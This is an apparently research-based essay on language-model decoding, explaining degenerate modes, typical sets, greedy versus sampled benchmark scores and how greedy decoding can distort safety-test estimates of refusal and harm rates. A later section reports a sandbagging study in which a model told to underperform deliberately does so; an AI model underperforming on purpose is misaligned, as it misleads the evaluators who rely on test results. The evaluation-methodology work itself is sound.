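A bad reply is the mode when ε ÷ M is greater than (1 − ε) ÷ N. Solving for ε gives

ε > M ÷ (M + N)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, more than a third of the data (10 ÷ 30) would have to be faulty before a bad translation became the mode. An author could write the abstract of a scientific paper in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good ways (about 10³⁰). With the same 10 bad texts, that threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were faulty, the mode would be a bad text, although someone sampling from the model would see a bad text only once in a trillion draws.

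The bad texts are rare as a group, but there are so few distinct ones that each gets a relatively large share of the probability. Yoshida and colleagues call them "low-entropy distractors". Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and it is low when a few outcomes hold most of the probability.

This would explain why long and open-ended inputs are affected most. The number of good replies grows exponentially with their length, while the probability of an empty reply stays about the same or falls slowly. This explanation also fits the finding that the most probable reply to a factual question with one answer tends to be sensible.

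Real training data does contain such noise. Davis Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives an example from Europarl, a widely used collection of translated European Parliament proceedings. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million German texts are paired with an empty English "translation". That is about 1 in 256, so the empty text is more probable than any single proper translation once there are more than about 256 equally likely ones. Eight choices between two wordings already give 256 translations.

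Eikema points out that models have rated empty translations as more probable than human ones even when the training data contained no empty translations, so deleting such examples would not always solve the problem. Yoshida replies that the data can still be damaged in other ways. In one Europarl pair, a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue" is translated only as "And". A model trained on many translations that break off early might reasonably give some probability to one that breaks off before the first word.

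The noise argument doesn't explain every case. When a version of GPT-2 was trained to finish short stories, its most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of them, although its training data was fairly clean. Yoshida attributes this to an error in the model, probably left over from its earlier training.

The three explanations are compatible. Noise or modelling error can give bad text some probability, and generalisation can lower the probability of each good text. But only the noise argument implies that a better model might not have a better mode. If that argument is right, a bad mode alone does not prove that a model learned badly.

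### When the mode is cleaner than the samples

Noise can also have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a spelling error. A sampled story has 10 errors on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

The mode, the single most probable story, has no spelling errors. Each word has a 0.9 probability of being spelled correctly, and all its misspellings share the remaining 0.1, so any particular misspelling makes a story at least nine times less probable. Stories with errors vastly outnumber those without, but each one is less probable than its correctly spelled version.

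For safety testing, this case is at least as worrying as the empty replies. A chatbot that gives long medical advice might have a 1 in 10 chance of making a dangerous mistake at each step, with many different mistakes possible. Its most probable answer could then be flawless, even though nearly all the answers patients receive contain a mistake. Greedy decoding would also give the flawless answer if the correct wording were the most probable choice at every token.

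### Why a refusal can be the mode

Refusals vary much less than most helpful replies. Yoshida's thesis lists "As an AI language model, I cannot..." among the kinds of text that can become the single most probable output for this reason, along with the empty text and "I don't know".

Yoshida gives the example of a request for a sonnet about language technology. A sonnet has about 100 words. If the poet can choose between even two options for each word, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sonnets. If they are all equally likely, each has a probability of at most about 1 in 10³⁰, so the reply "I can't." is more probable than any single sonnet if its own probability is higher than that.

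Training on human ratings is unlikely to push the probability of "I can't." below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose the training worked ideally and left only replies that raters give top marks. The probability of "I can't." would then be at least the chance that the original model writes it, multiplied by the chance that a rater gives it top marks by mistake. For the product to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, at least one of those chances would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁵.

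The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request for a weapon recipe 1% of the time and complies the other 99%. If the refusals have five equally likely wordings, each has a probability of 0.2%. If the recipe involves nine choices between two equally likely wordings, it has 512 versions, each with a probability of about 0.19%. The mode is therefore a refusal, although 99 users out of 100 get the recipe. The mode was a refusal for the same reason in both of the toy models described earlier, but refusals are far rarer here.

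Real chatbots spread their probability less evenly than this. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for the sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the poems started with "Upon". If some helpful replies are much more probable than others, the refusal has to be more probable than the most probable one. It still easily can be when replies are long, because the most probable 100-token reply can easily have a probability below 1 in 10,000. A refusal that appears once in 10,000 responses would then be more probable.

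The most probable reply tends to come from the behaviour with the fewest wordings, which isn't always the safe one. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. The chatbot might answer "Yes." with a probability of 5%, while the other 95% is spread over thousands of differently worded warnings, each less likely than "Yes." The most probable reply is then the dangerous one, and it makes the chatbot look worse than it is.

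### Does this mean that greedy tests mislead?

Greedy decoding often misses the most probable text, so the fact that this text is often useless doesn't show that greedy tests are useless. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of sentences and never produced an empty translation. Its BLEU score was 29.3, compared with 2.1 for the modes.

Greedy decoding avoids the empty text because it picks the most probable first token. As in the toy models, a first token's probability is the combined probability of all the replies that start with it. The empty reply has only the probability of the end marker at that step, which for LLaMA was typically about 1 in 9,000.

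The same pooling makes it much harder for a rare refusal to become the greedy reply. Suppose that every refusal starts with the same token and that refusals have a total probability r. The remaining probability, 1 − r, is split evenly among k other first tokens, all of which lead to compliance. If the first token settles the matter, greedy decoding refuses when

r > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

This is the noise formula again, with M = 1 and N = k. But k counts first tokens instead of whole replies, so it might be a dozen instead of 2¹⁰⁰. With 12 equally likely ways to start a compliant reply, the refusal rate has to exceed 7.7% for the greedy reply to be a refusal. If 90% of the compliant replies started with the same word, as GPT-4's sonnets did, the refusal rate would have to exceed 47%.

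So greedy decoding can still be badly misleading. In the case with 12 openings, a chatbot that complies with 90% of requests for a weapon recipe would refuse every time in a greedy test. The error is largest when compliant replies start in many different ways or when some share an opening with the refusals, and it shrinks when nearly all compliant replies start alike. These patterns depend on the model and prompt, and the research on empty modes did not measure them.

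Holtzman and colleagues' loops are more direct evidence against greedy decoding, because greedy decoding produced them. But they came from GPT-2, which wasn't trained as a chatbot and was continuing web pages. Chat models usually give fluent greedy replies to ordinary prompts, although loops remain a problem for some models that reason at length before they answer.

When the most probable text is fluent, it can mislead a tester. A polite refusal, for example, reads the same whether the model refuses 99% of the time or 10%. A tester who reads an empty page or the same sentence 20 times knows at once that something has gone wrong, though an automatic scorer that only checks for harmful content may miss the problem and count the reply as safe.

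The work on degenerate modes shows that a model's most probable text can be unlike nearly everything else it writes. These experiments measured the quality of translations and stories, and the modes of models answering ordinary instructions, so they don't show how far a greedy safety score is from the true rate. To measure that gap, researchers have to compare a model's greedy replies to safety prompts with many sampled replies from the same model to the same prompts.

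## Do typical outputs give a better picture?

If a model's most probable text is often unlike nearly everything else it writes, its typical outputs might describe it better. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, has an exact definition of "typical" that dates back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. The definition explains why random samples rarely look like the most probable text, and it has inspired new ways of choosing tokens. But it is based on how predictable a text is rather than on what the text does, which is what a safety test examines.

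### Surprise, entropy and the typical set

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprise of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its tokens.

Entropy, written H, is the average surprise:

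H = sum of p × (−log₂ p) over all outcomes

Now take a source that produces sequences of n symbols, with an entropy of H per symbol. Its typical set contains every sequence whose average surprise is close to H:

H − ε < (surprise of the sequence) ÷ n < H + ε

where ε is a small margin that we choose. For a well-behaved source, long sequences almost always fall in this set. However small the margin, the probability of landing inside it approaches 1 as n grows. The set has roughly 2^(nH) members, each with a probability of roughly 2^(−nH). This result is the asymptotic equipartition property. "Well-behaved" means that the rules for the next symbol don't change with its position (the source is stationary) and that one long enough sequence reveals all of the source's statistics (it is ergodic).

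### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and we toss it 100 times. Heads is more likely than tails on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so we would almost certainly never see it. About 98% of the time, the 100 tosses give between 60 and 80 heads.

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads | Surprise per toss |
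|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.51 bits |
| 90 | 6.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.0001% | 0.64 bits |
| 80 | 1.4 × 10⁻²³ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.8% | 0.76 bits |
| 70 | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.7% | 0.88 bits |
| 60 | 6.2 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 1.00 bits |

If you flip a coin 100 times and it has a 70% chance of landing heads each time, all heads is about 100 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 70 heads. But there are so many sequences with 70 heads that getting one of them is far more probable than getting all heads.

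Heads has a surprise of 0.51 bits and tails 1.74, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits per toss. For 100 tosses and a margin of 0.125 bits, the typical set consists of the sequences with 60 to 80 heads. These are about 3% of all possible sequences but have 98% of the probability. With 1,000 tosses and the same margin, a sequence would fall outside the set less than once in a billion tries. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.51 bits per toss at any length, so it is never typical at this margin.

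Greedy decoding applied to this coin would produce 100 heads. Someone who saw only that output would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

We tend to think of "about 70 heads" as a single outcome and forget how many sequences it covers. The same mistake is easy to make with models of images, sound or text. When a model's outputs have many parts, we can usually learn little about the other samples from the most probable one. For example, WaveNet, a model that generates speech as a long series of tiny sound samples, produces complete silence under greedy decoding, even when it is given text to read aloud.

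Whether the most probable outcome is a good summary depends largely on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we record only the number of heads, the most probable result is 70, which summarises the coin well. Similarly, if we sort replies into behaviour classes, the majority behaviour can be informative even when the single most probable reply is not.

### The probability-quality paradox

Readers prefer machine-written text that the model rates as more probable, but only up to a point, after which they like it less. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, suggest that this is because people use language to convey information, so text with too little surprise is dull and text with too much is hard to follow. They therefore predicted that natural-sounding text would have a level of surprise close to the model's entropy.

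To test this, they had one model write stories and another summarise news articles, using methods that ranged from greedy decoding to plain sampling. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task, along with texts by human writers. The surprise of the human texts and of the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to be much too predictable. Texts whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than the rest.

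This is good evidence that very predictable text reads badly. It is much weaker evidence about very surprising text, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the surprising side. They were rare because nearly all the methods favour probable text.

### Locally typical sampling

A sentence with one absurd word and ten very obvious ones might have a normal average surprise, even though the sentence is unusual. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, therefore apply the idea of typicality to each word separately. In human-written text for three tasks, they measured the gap between each word's surprise and the entropy of the model's predictions at that point. The gaps clustered around zero. Any accurate model would give an average gap near zero, so the tightness of the clustering is more informative than its center.

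Their method for generating text has five steps, which the program repeats for every token:

1. Compute the entropy of the probabilities for the next token.
2. Find how far each token's surprise is from that entropy.
3. Sort the tokens, starting with the smallest distance.
4. Keep tokens from the top of the list until their total probability passes a chosen threshold.
5. Rescale the probabilities of those tokens to add up to 1, and draw one at random.

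This method can exclude the most probable token. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.52 bits. The most probable token has a surprise of 1.32 bits, which differs from the entropy by 1.20, while the others each have a surprise of 3.32 bits, which differs by 0.80. With a threshold of 0.55, the method keeps the six less likely tokens and drops the most probable one. But if one token has a probability of 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each, the most probable token's surprise is the closest to the entropy, so the method keeps it.

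The gains were modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave stories from locally typical sampling 4.15, against 4.13 for plain sampling and 4.12 for the human originals, with a standard error of 0.02 on each score. For news summaries, beam search scored slightly higher (4.35 against 4.32). Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in avoiding repetitive stories, which it did over a wide range of thresholds, while top-k and top-p sampling needed more careful tuning.

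### Why steer towards a set that sampling already reaches?

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, find it paradoxical that methods are designed to steer towards the typical set when random samples almost always fall in it already. Their answer is that samples fall in the *model's* typical set, which can differ from that of human language. Even if a model is nearly right about each next token, the errors can add up over a long text until the model's entropy is far from the correct value.

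Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this drift in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They took base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further as assistants, from four families, the largest with about 70 billion weights. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. In human text, the average surprise per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but when the models continued from their own words, the entropy per token kept rising.

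This probably happens because a model occasionally draws a rare token it has hardly seen in training, which makes its next predictions less certain and another odd token more likely. On articles and stories, the error barely shrank as models got larger. Cutting it to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much training data at the rate Cao and colleagues give as an example. The error shrank faster on computer programs. Training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy, and in some of the largest models it ended up too low.

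Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, corrects the drift by looking ahead. It adjusts the probability p of each possible next token according to how uncertain the model would be after choosing it:

new probability = p × e^(−α × F) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all tokens)

where F is the entropy that the model expects over the next few tokens. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and the user picks the value that best fits a set of reference texts. A positive α favours tokens with predictable continuations, and a negative α favours variety. Working out F for every token would be far too slow, so the program uses upper and lower limits on F to rule out most candidates first.

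With ChatGPT-5 as the judge, stories written with EPIC beat those from a standard sampling method 58% of the time, while stories from locally typical sampling did so 43% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, EPIC got 85% right, greedy decoding 79% and locally typical sampling at most 74%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 82 problems, in which case EPIC would have solved only five more than greedy decoding. Still, greedy decoding did better than locally typical sampling, which shows that typical text isn't always best when a question has one correct answer.

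These methods alter the model's output distribution to get better writing, as lowering the temperature does, so using them in a test changes the system being tested. If a company's chatbot uses plain sampling, a test with Ahmed and Singh's method would measure a different system. The typical set that matters for a model's dispositions is the model's own, even if it doesn't look much like human writing.

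### Refusals and compliance can have different entropies

The coin follows the same rule on every toss, but a language model's predictions can depend on everything earlier in the text, and its reply ends once the end marker appears. As Meister and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the paradox, most language models are therefore neither stationary nor ergodic, so the usual typical set isn't guaranteed to exist.

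This matters for safety because a single early token can lead to very different replies. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request 90% of the time, in stock phrases with a surprise of 0.1 bits per token. The other 10% of the time it complies, in varied wordings with 1.1 bits per token. If all replies are equally long, the entropy is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.2 bits per token. (The choice between refusing and complying adds less than half a bit to the whole reply, which is negligible if the reply is long.) With the 0.125-bit margin used for the coin, the typical set includes the refusals but leaves out every compliant reply, even though one user in ten would receive one. If the chatbot refused half the time, the entropy would be 0.6 bits per token and neither kind of reply would be typical.

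*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version of the theorem that does hold for language models. It compares a text's average surprise with the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text, instead of with one figure for the whole model. The two are almost always close for long texts that the model generates, even repetitive and badly written ones. On this definition, the refusals and the compliant replies in the example are both typical. That is more accurate, but a set that includes both kinds of reply doesn't show how often each occurs.

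### Short and predictable replies

The mode contrasts with typical outputs only when there are many uncertain choices. In three tosses of the biased coin, the most probable sequence is three heads, which comes up 34% of the time and so isn't an unusual result.

In *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, Gelman (2020) shows the same effect with random points in a 10-dimensional space. When the margin was wide enough for the typical set to hold 97% of the probability, the set also included the mode. In 100 dimensions, a typical set holding 99% of the probability would exclude the mode.

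Many chatbot replies are highly predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of Meta's Llama models, which is roughly the number of plausible options for each next token (2 to the power of the entropy per token in bits). Training the models as assistants cut it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of replies, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over 10 tokens, that is equivalent to going from about 62 billion equally likely openings to about six.

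With so few options, the most probable opening can be the usual one. If each of the 10 tokens is a choice between one with probability 0.955 and one alternative, the branching factor is about 1.2 and 63% of replies have the more probable token in all 10 positions. Any set of openings that holds 98% of the probability must include that one. This helps explain Yang and colleagues' finding that the method of choosing tokens makes less difference for such models.

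Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually fell as a text went on, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which removes the unlikely tokens that throw a model off course.

Even when a model's entropy is low, its most probable output isn't typical if the text is long enough. Mudireddy and colleagues found that a Llama model had practically memorised a passage from *Alice in Wonderland*, giving each next token a probability of about 99% on average. Even so, they calculate that a random sample would stray from the passage after about 100 tokens.

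### A typical reply can still be harmful

Even where the theorem applies perfectly, it describes how surprising a model's outputs are, not how the model behaves. Suppose a chatbot has 1,024 possible replies to a request, all equally likely. Each has a surprise of 10 bits, which is also the entropy, so every reply is typical. The harm rate is about 0.1% if one reply is harmful and 50% if 512 are, but the surprises are the same in both cases. So a harmful reply can be typical even if harmful replies as a class are very rare.

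If a fair picture only has to predict the next reply, a typical output is more useful than a degenerate mode, because it gives a good idea of the length and style to expect. It is a less reliable guide to what the model will do, since a reply drawn at random may not show the behaviour found in most replies.

We can estimate the rate of harm by counting the harmful replies in a sample, and knowing which replies are typical doesn't improve that estimate. Discarding the atypical replies could even ruin it, as in the example where every compliant reply fell outside the typical set.

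Typical outputs are least useful for showing everything a model might do, because they exclude rare behaviour. A set of typical replies that holds 99.9% of the probability leaves out 0.1%, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies (0.01%) could fall entirely outside it. A developer could read every reply in the set, find them all harmless, and still miss a harmful behaviour that would affect about 100 of every million people who sent the request.

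## When does the most probable answer summarise a model's choices well?

Many questions about a model are about how it chooses between a few actions, such as answering yes or no, or recommending one of two options. In these cases, the model's most common choice can be a good summary of its behaviour, and we can calculate exactly how inaccurate that summary is.

### The error of a majority summary

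Suppose a test has n prompts and two possible acts, "yes" and "no". Let pᵢ be the behaviour rate of "yes" on prompt i. A majority summary records "yes" if pᵢ is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise, so the share of "yes" it reports is

M = (number of prompts with pᵢ > 1/2) ÷ n

If users send every prompt equally often, the true share of "yes" among their replies is the average rate:

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

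When pᵢ is above 1/2, the summary counts a full "yes" and overstates the rate by 1 − pᵢ. Otherwise it counts nothing and understates the rate by pᵢ. The difference is therefore

M − R = [sum of (1 − pᵢ) where pᵢ > 1/2, minus sum of pᵢ elsewhere] ÷ n

The error on each prompt equals the probability of the less common act. Overstatements and understatements can cancel when errors are added across prompts, but not when someone uses the summary to predict single replies, because the prediction is wrong whenever the less common act occurs.

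| Rate of "yes" | Majority summary | True average | Replies mispredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every prompt | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 on every prompt | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 on half the prompts, 0.8 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 20% |

If "yes" stands for a harmful reply, the summary makes the model in the top row look perfectly safe and the one in the middle row look worse than it is. In the bottom row the total is exactly right, but on every prompt one reply in five differs from the summary.

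The gap between M and R is never larger than the share of mispredicted replies. The gap and the share are both small when the rates are near 0 or 1. For instance, if every rate is below 0.02 or above 0.98, neither can exceed 2%.

All this assumes that the tester has found the majority behaviour. Greedy decoding always finds it if the model answers with a single token and only one token stands for each act. It can miss the majority behaviour in longer replies, as it did for Model A.

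### How lopsided are real choices?

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the advice that 25 models give in everyday dilemmas. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations, each with two possible courses of action. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The models answered in their own words, and a separate model matched each reply to one of the two actions. Ten people also chose an action for each situation.

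Each model responded to each situation 20 times at temperature 1. The researchers measured agreement, the share of replies that favoured the more common action. Even where people divided about evenly, agreement within a model averaged more than 91%, so predicting the more common action every time would be wrong for fewer than 9% of replies. Small samples exaggerate agreement, but not by enough to explain this result, since a model that chose by coin toss would average only about 59% over 20 replies.

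The prompt required the models to commit to one action, which discouraged hedging. Users who don't insist on a clear answer may see more variety. High agreement on one kind of question also doesn't show that a model has a general trait. All 25 models rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

Voting advice gives a similar figure with more than two options. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend a party twice to each of 6,022 survey respondents. The model named the same party both times in 85% of cases. The chance that two independent draws match can't exceed the probability of the most likely option, so the most likely party must have had an average probability of at least 85%.

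Models vary more when they have to pick a point on a scale. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare on five- or seven-point scales, 10 times in each condition. The most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of a model's replies, depending on the question. At 63%, more than a third of the replies differ from the most common rating, although some may be neighbouring ratings that mean nearly the same thing.

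### Why post-training narrows a model's choices

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. One common form, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example replies. If the data contain only one reply to a prompt, the best possible fit gives that reply a probability of 1.

Another form rewards the model for replies that people or other models prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

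new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all replies)

β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one earns 0.2 more reward. At β = 1, training raises the probability of the higher-reward reply only to 55%. At β = 10 it reaches 88%, and at β = 30 it reaches 99.8%. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give one reply almost every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the aim of maximising average reward is enough to produce this collapse.

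Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism versus collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon favoured the trained side on nearly all new multiple-choice questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. But the researchers counted only which option had the higher probability, so a rise in the trained side's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question would have looked like a jump from 0% to 100%.

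Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how concentrated a model's choices are. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick one option 70% of the time and another 30%. It picked the 70% option in all 200 calls at temperature 1. They also had it answer survey questions in the role of various people. For 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls.

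They then tested copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had released from each stage of training. They asked each copy to follow several stated distributions and measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the one it produced, which is the share of replies that would have to change for the two to match.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the request |
|---|---|
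| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

A model that can't randomise on request isn't necessarily expressing a firm preference. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also describes this difficulty, with results that varied far less between runs than independent draws would. The survey answers are better evidence about choices because nobody asked for random answers.

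### Where the narrowing is weak

How much the outputs narrow depends on the training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series. They drew 16 replies per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Two versions with full post-training kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity, while versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. These last versions were less polished, though. On story writing, for example, a judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

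In the fully trained versions, replies became more alike in meaning, while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. The majority behaviour is most useful in this situation, because many different wordings amount to the same act. But similar replies can still disagree. On contested topics, replies from one of these versions, which reasons before answering, tended to contradict each other, according to an automatic measure.

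Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small chat models with people. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, then divided each model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. On surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they instead scored how similar two programs were, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

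A ratio of 1.6 can mean a very lopsided choice. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two of them agree half the time. For a model with that ratio, two of its answers would match 80% of the time, so it would give one answer about 89% of the time and the other about 11%.

### Greedy scores on capability benchmarks

In a capability test, the two acts are answering correctly and answering incorrectly. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the score from greedy decoding with the average score over 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. The table lists the greedy score first, then the sampled average.

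| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (short answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling. The gaps were small where the final answer was short or came from a list, and largest in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. Switching methods could also reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) but lost under sampling (16.1 against 18.4). AlpacaEval, a set of simpler requests, was an exception, as most models did slightly better there under sampling.

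In one GSM8K problem, a boy has signed up for 10 karate classes for $60, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost works out at more than $10 per class attended. The question is how many classes he can miss, and the answer is 4, because $60 covers six classes at $10 each. Qwen2-7B got this right under greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning, but the greedy reply reached 4 by subtracting the $6 price of a class from 10, which makes no sense. Greedy scoring therefore gives the model full credit for a problem that it solved by luck and rarely solves when sampled.

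Yang and colleagues found that sampling settings matter less for chat models when they tested models on science questions, comparing a temperature of 0.6 and mild top-p sampling with plain sampling at temperature 1. Under plain sampling, the score of a 70-billion-weight Llama base model fell from 78.0 to 63.5, while its chat version fell from 78.5 to 75.9. But an 8-billion-weight chat model still lost about a fifth of its score, falling from 63.0 to 50.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current models.

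Sometimes a difference between conditions appears under both greedy decoding and sampling, but the average answer changes. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models how likely a speaker thinks something is when the speaker calls it, say, "probable". Under greedy decoding, the models tended to give higher numbers if the speaker's statement was true. When the researchers repeated the test with three OpenAI models at temperature 1, the bias remained, but GPT-4o's average answers dropped by about 20 percentage points.

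### Scoring the top answer can favour a worse model

Some researchers use language models to simulate how people answer surveys or make decisions. They commonly score a simulation by checking whether the model's most probable answer matches the one answer a person gave. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) show in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that a useless model can score as high as a perfect one on this test, or higher.

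Suppose we ask someone what matters most in a job. On different days they would say salary (40%), stability (30%), personal interest (20%) or work-life balance (10%). A perfect model has exactly these probabilities, so its top answer is salary. Three things can go wrong:

- If the recorded answer is "salary", a model that always says "salary" scores as well as the perfect one, though its total variation distance from the person is 0.6.
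- If the recorded answer is "personal interest", the perfect model scores zero. So does a model that always says "stability", which is off by 0.7.
- If the recorded answer is "stability", the model that always says "stability" is right and the perfect model is wrong.

More data would solve only part of the problem. If we recorded the person's answer many times, the perfect model would score 40% and the "stability" model 30%, so the better model would rank higher. But the model that always says "salary" would still score 40%, the same as the perfect model. To distinguish those two, we have to compare probabilities as well as top answers.

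For any model that always gives the same answer, the distance is at least 1 minus the probability of the person's likeliest answer. Wang and colleagues relate this to a "subjectivity coefficient" s, the entropy of the person's answers divided by the highest entropy possible with K options. For three or more options,

distance ≥ (s × log K − log 2) ÷ log(K − 1)

In the job example, s is 0.92, so the distance must be at least 0.53. The best constant answer, "salary", is at a distance of 0.6. For a mathematics problem with one accepted answer, s is close to 0, and the top answer leaves out almost nothing. The habit of scoring a single answer comes from tests made up of such problems.

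### When single answers shift but the overall pattern holds

If no option has a clear lead, a small change to the prompt can alter the greedy answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) reports an example from a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. He gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each, labelled A to J, and told them to underperform. Only Llama-3-8B clearly did so. He then rotated the options so that every answer had a new letter, and asked again, using greedy decoding both times.

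Llama-3-8B chose the same letter as before on only 37.3% of the questions. It followed its earlier answer to the new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. Someone looking at individual questions would see no consistent rule. Yet across all 2,000 questions the letters hardly changed:

| Letter chosen | Original order | Rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

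The total variation distance between the two sets of letters was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between the model's honest answers and its sandbagging ones. The model mostly picked letters near the middle of the list, whatever answers they stood for. In the rotated test, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

Cacioli's explanation is that the greedy answer depends on the whole prompt, so new text beside each letter can change which letter is most likely, even if the model leans towards E throughout. Sampling supports this. When the model answered each question five times at temperature 0.7, the most common letter made up only 47.4% of replies on average, so many of the greedy answers were probably only slightly more likely than the next letter.

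The stable pattern here is in the distribution of greedy answers across many questions, not in the output distribution for any one question. A large set of greedy replies can therefore show a general tendency that is hard to see in single replies. The voting study shows a milder version of this pattern. On the second run, the model changed its recommendation for 15% of respondents, but each party's overall share stayed almost the same.

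## Do safety tests run at greedy decoding understate harmful behaviour?

A safety test run at greedy decoding can miss harm that sampling would reveal, but it can also count a request as a complete failure when some sampled replies would be refusals. Researchers have mostly looked for missed harm, and they have found some in every model they examined closely. There is much less evidence about which error is larger over a whole test, and the few comparisons of averages disagree.

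Some safety tests use sampling instead of greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding dominant in robustness research. But *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, describes sampling at temperature 1 as the most common setting for measuring harmfulness, and uses greedy decoding for mathematics problems.

### Why the direction varies

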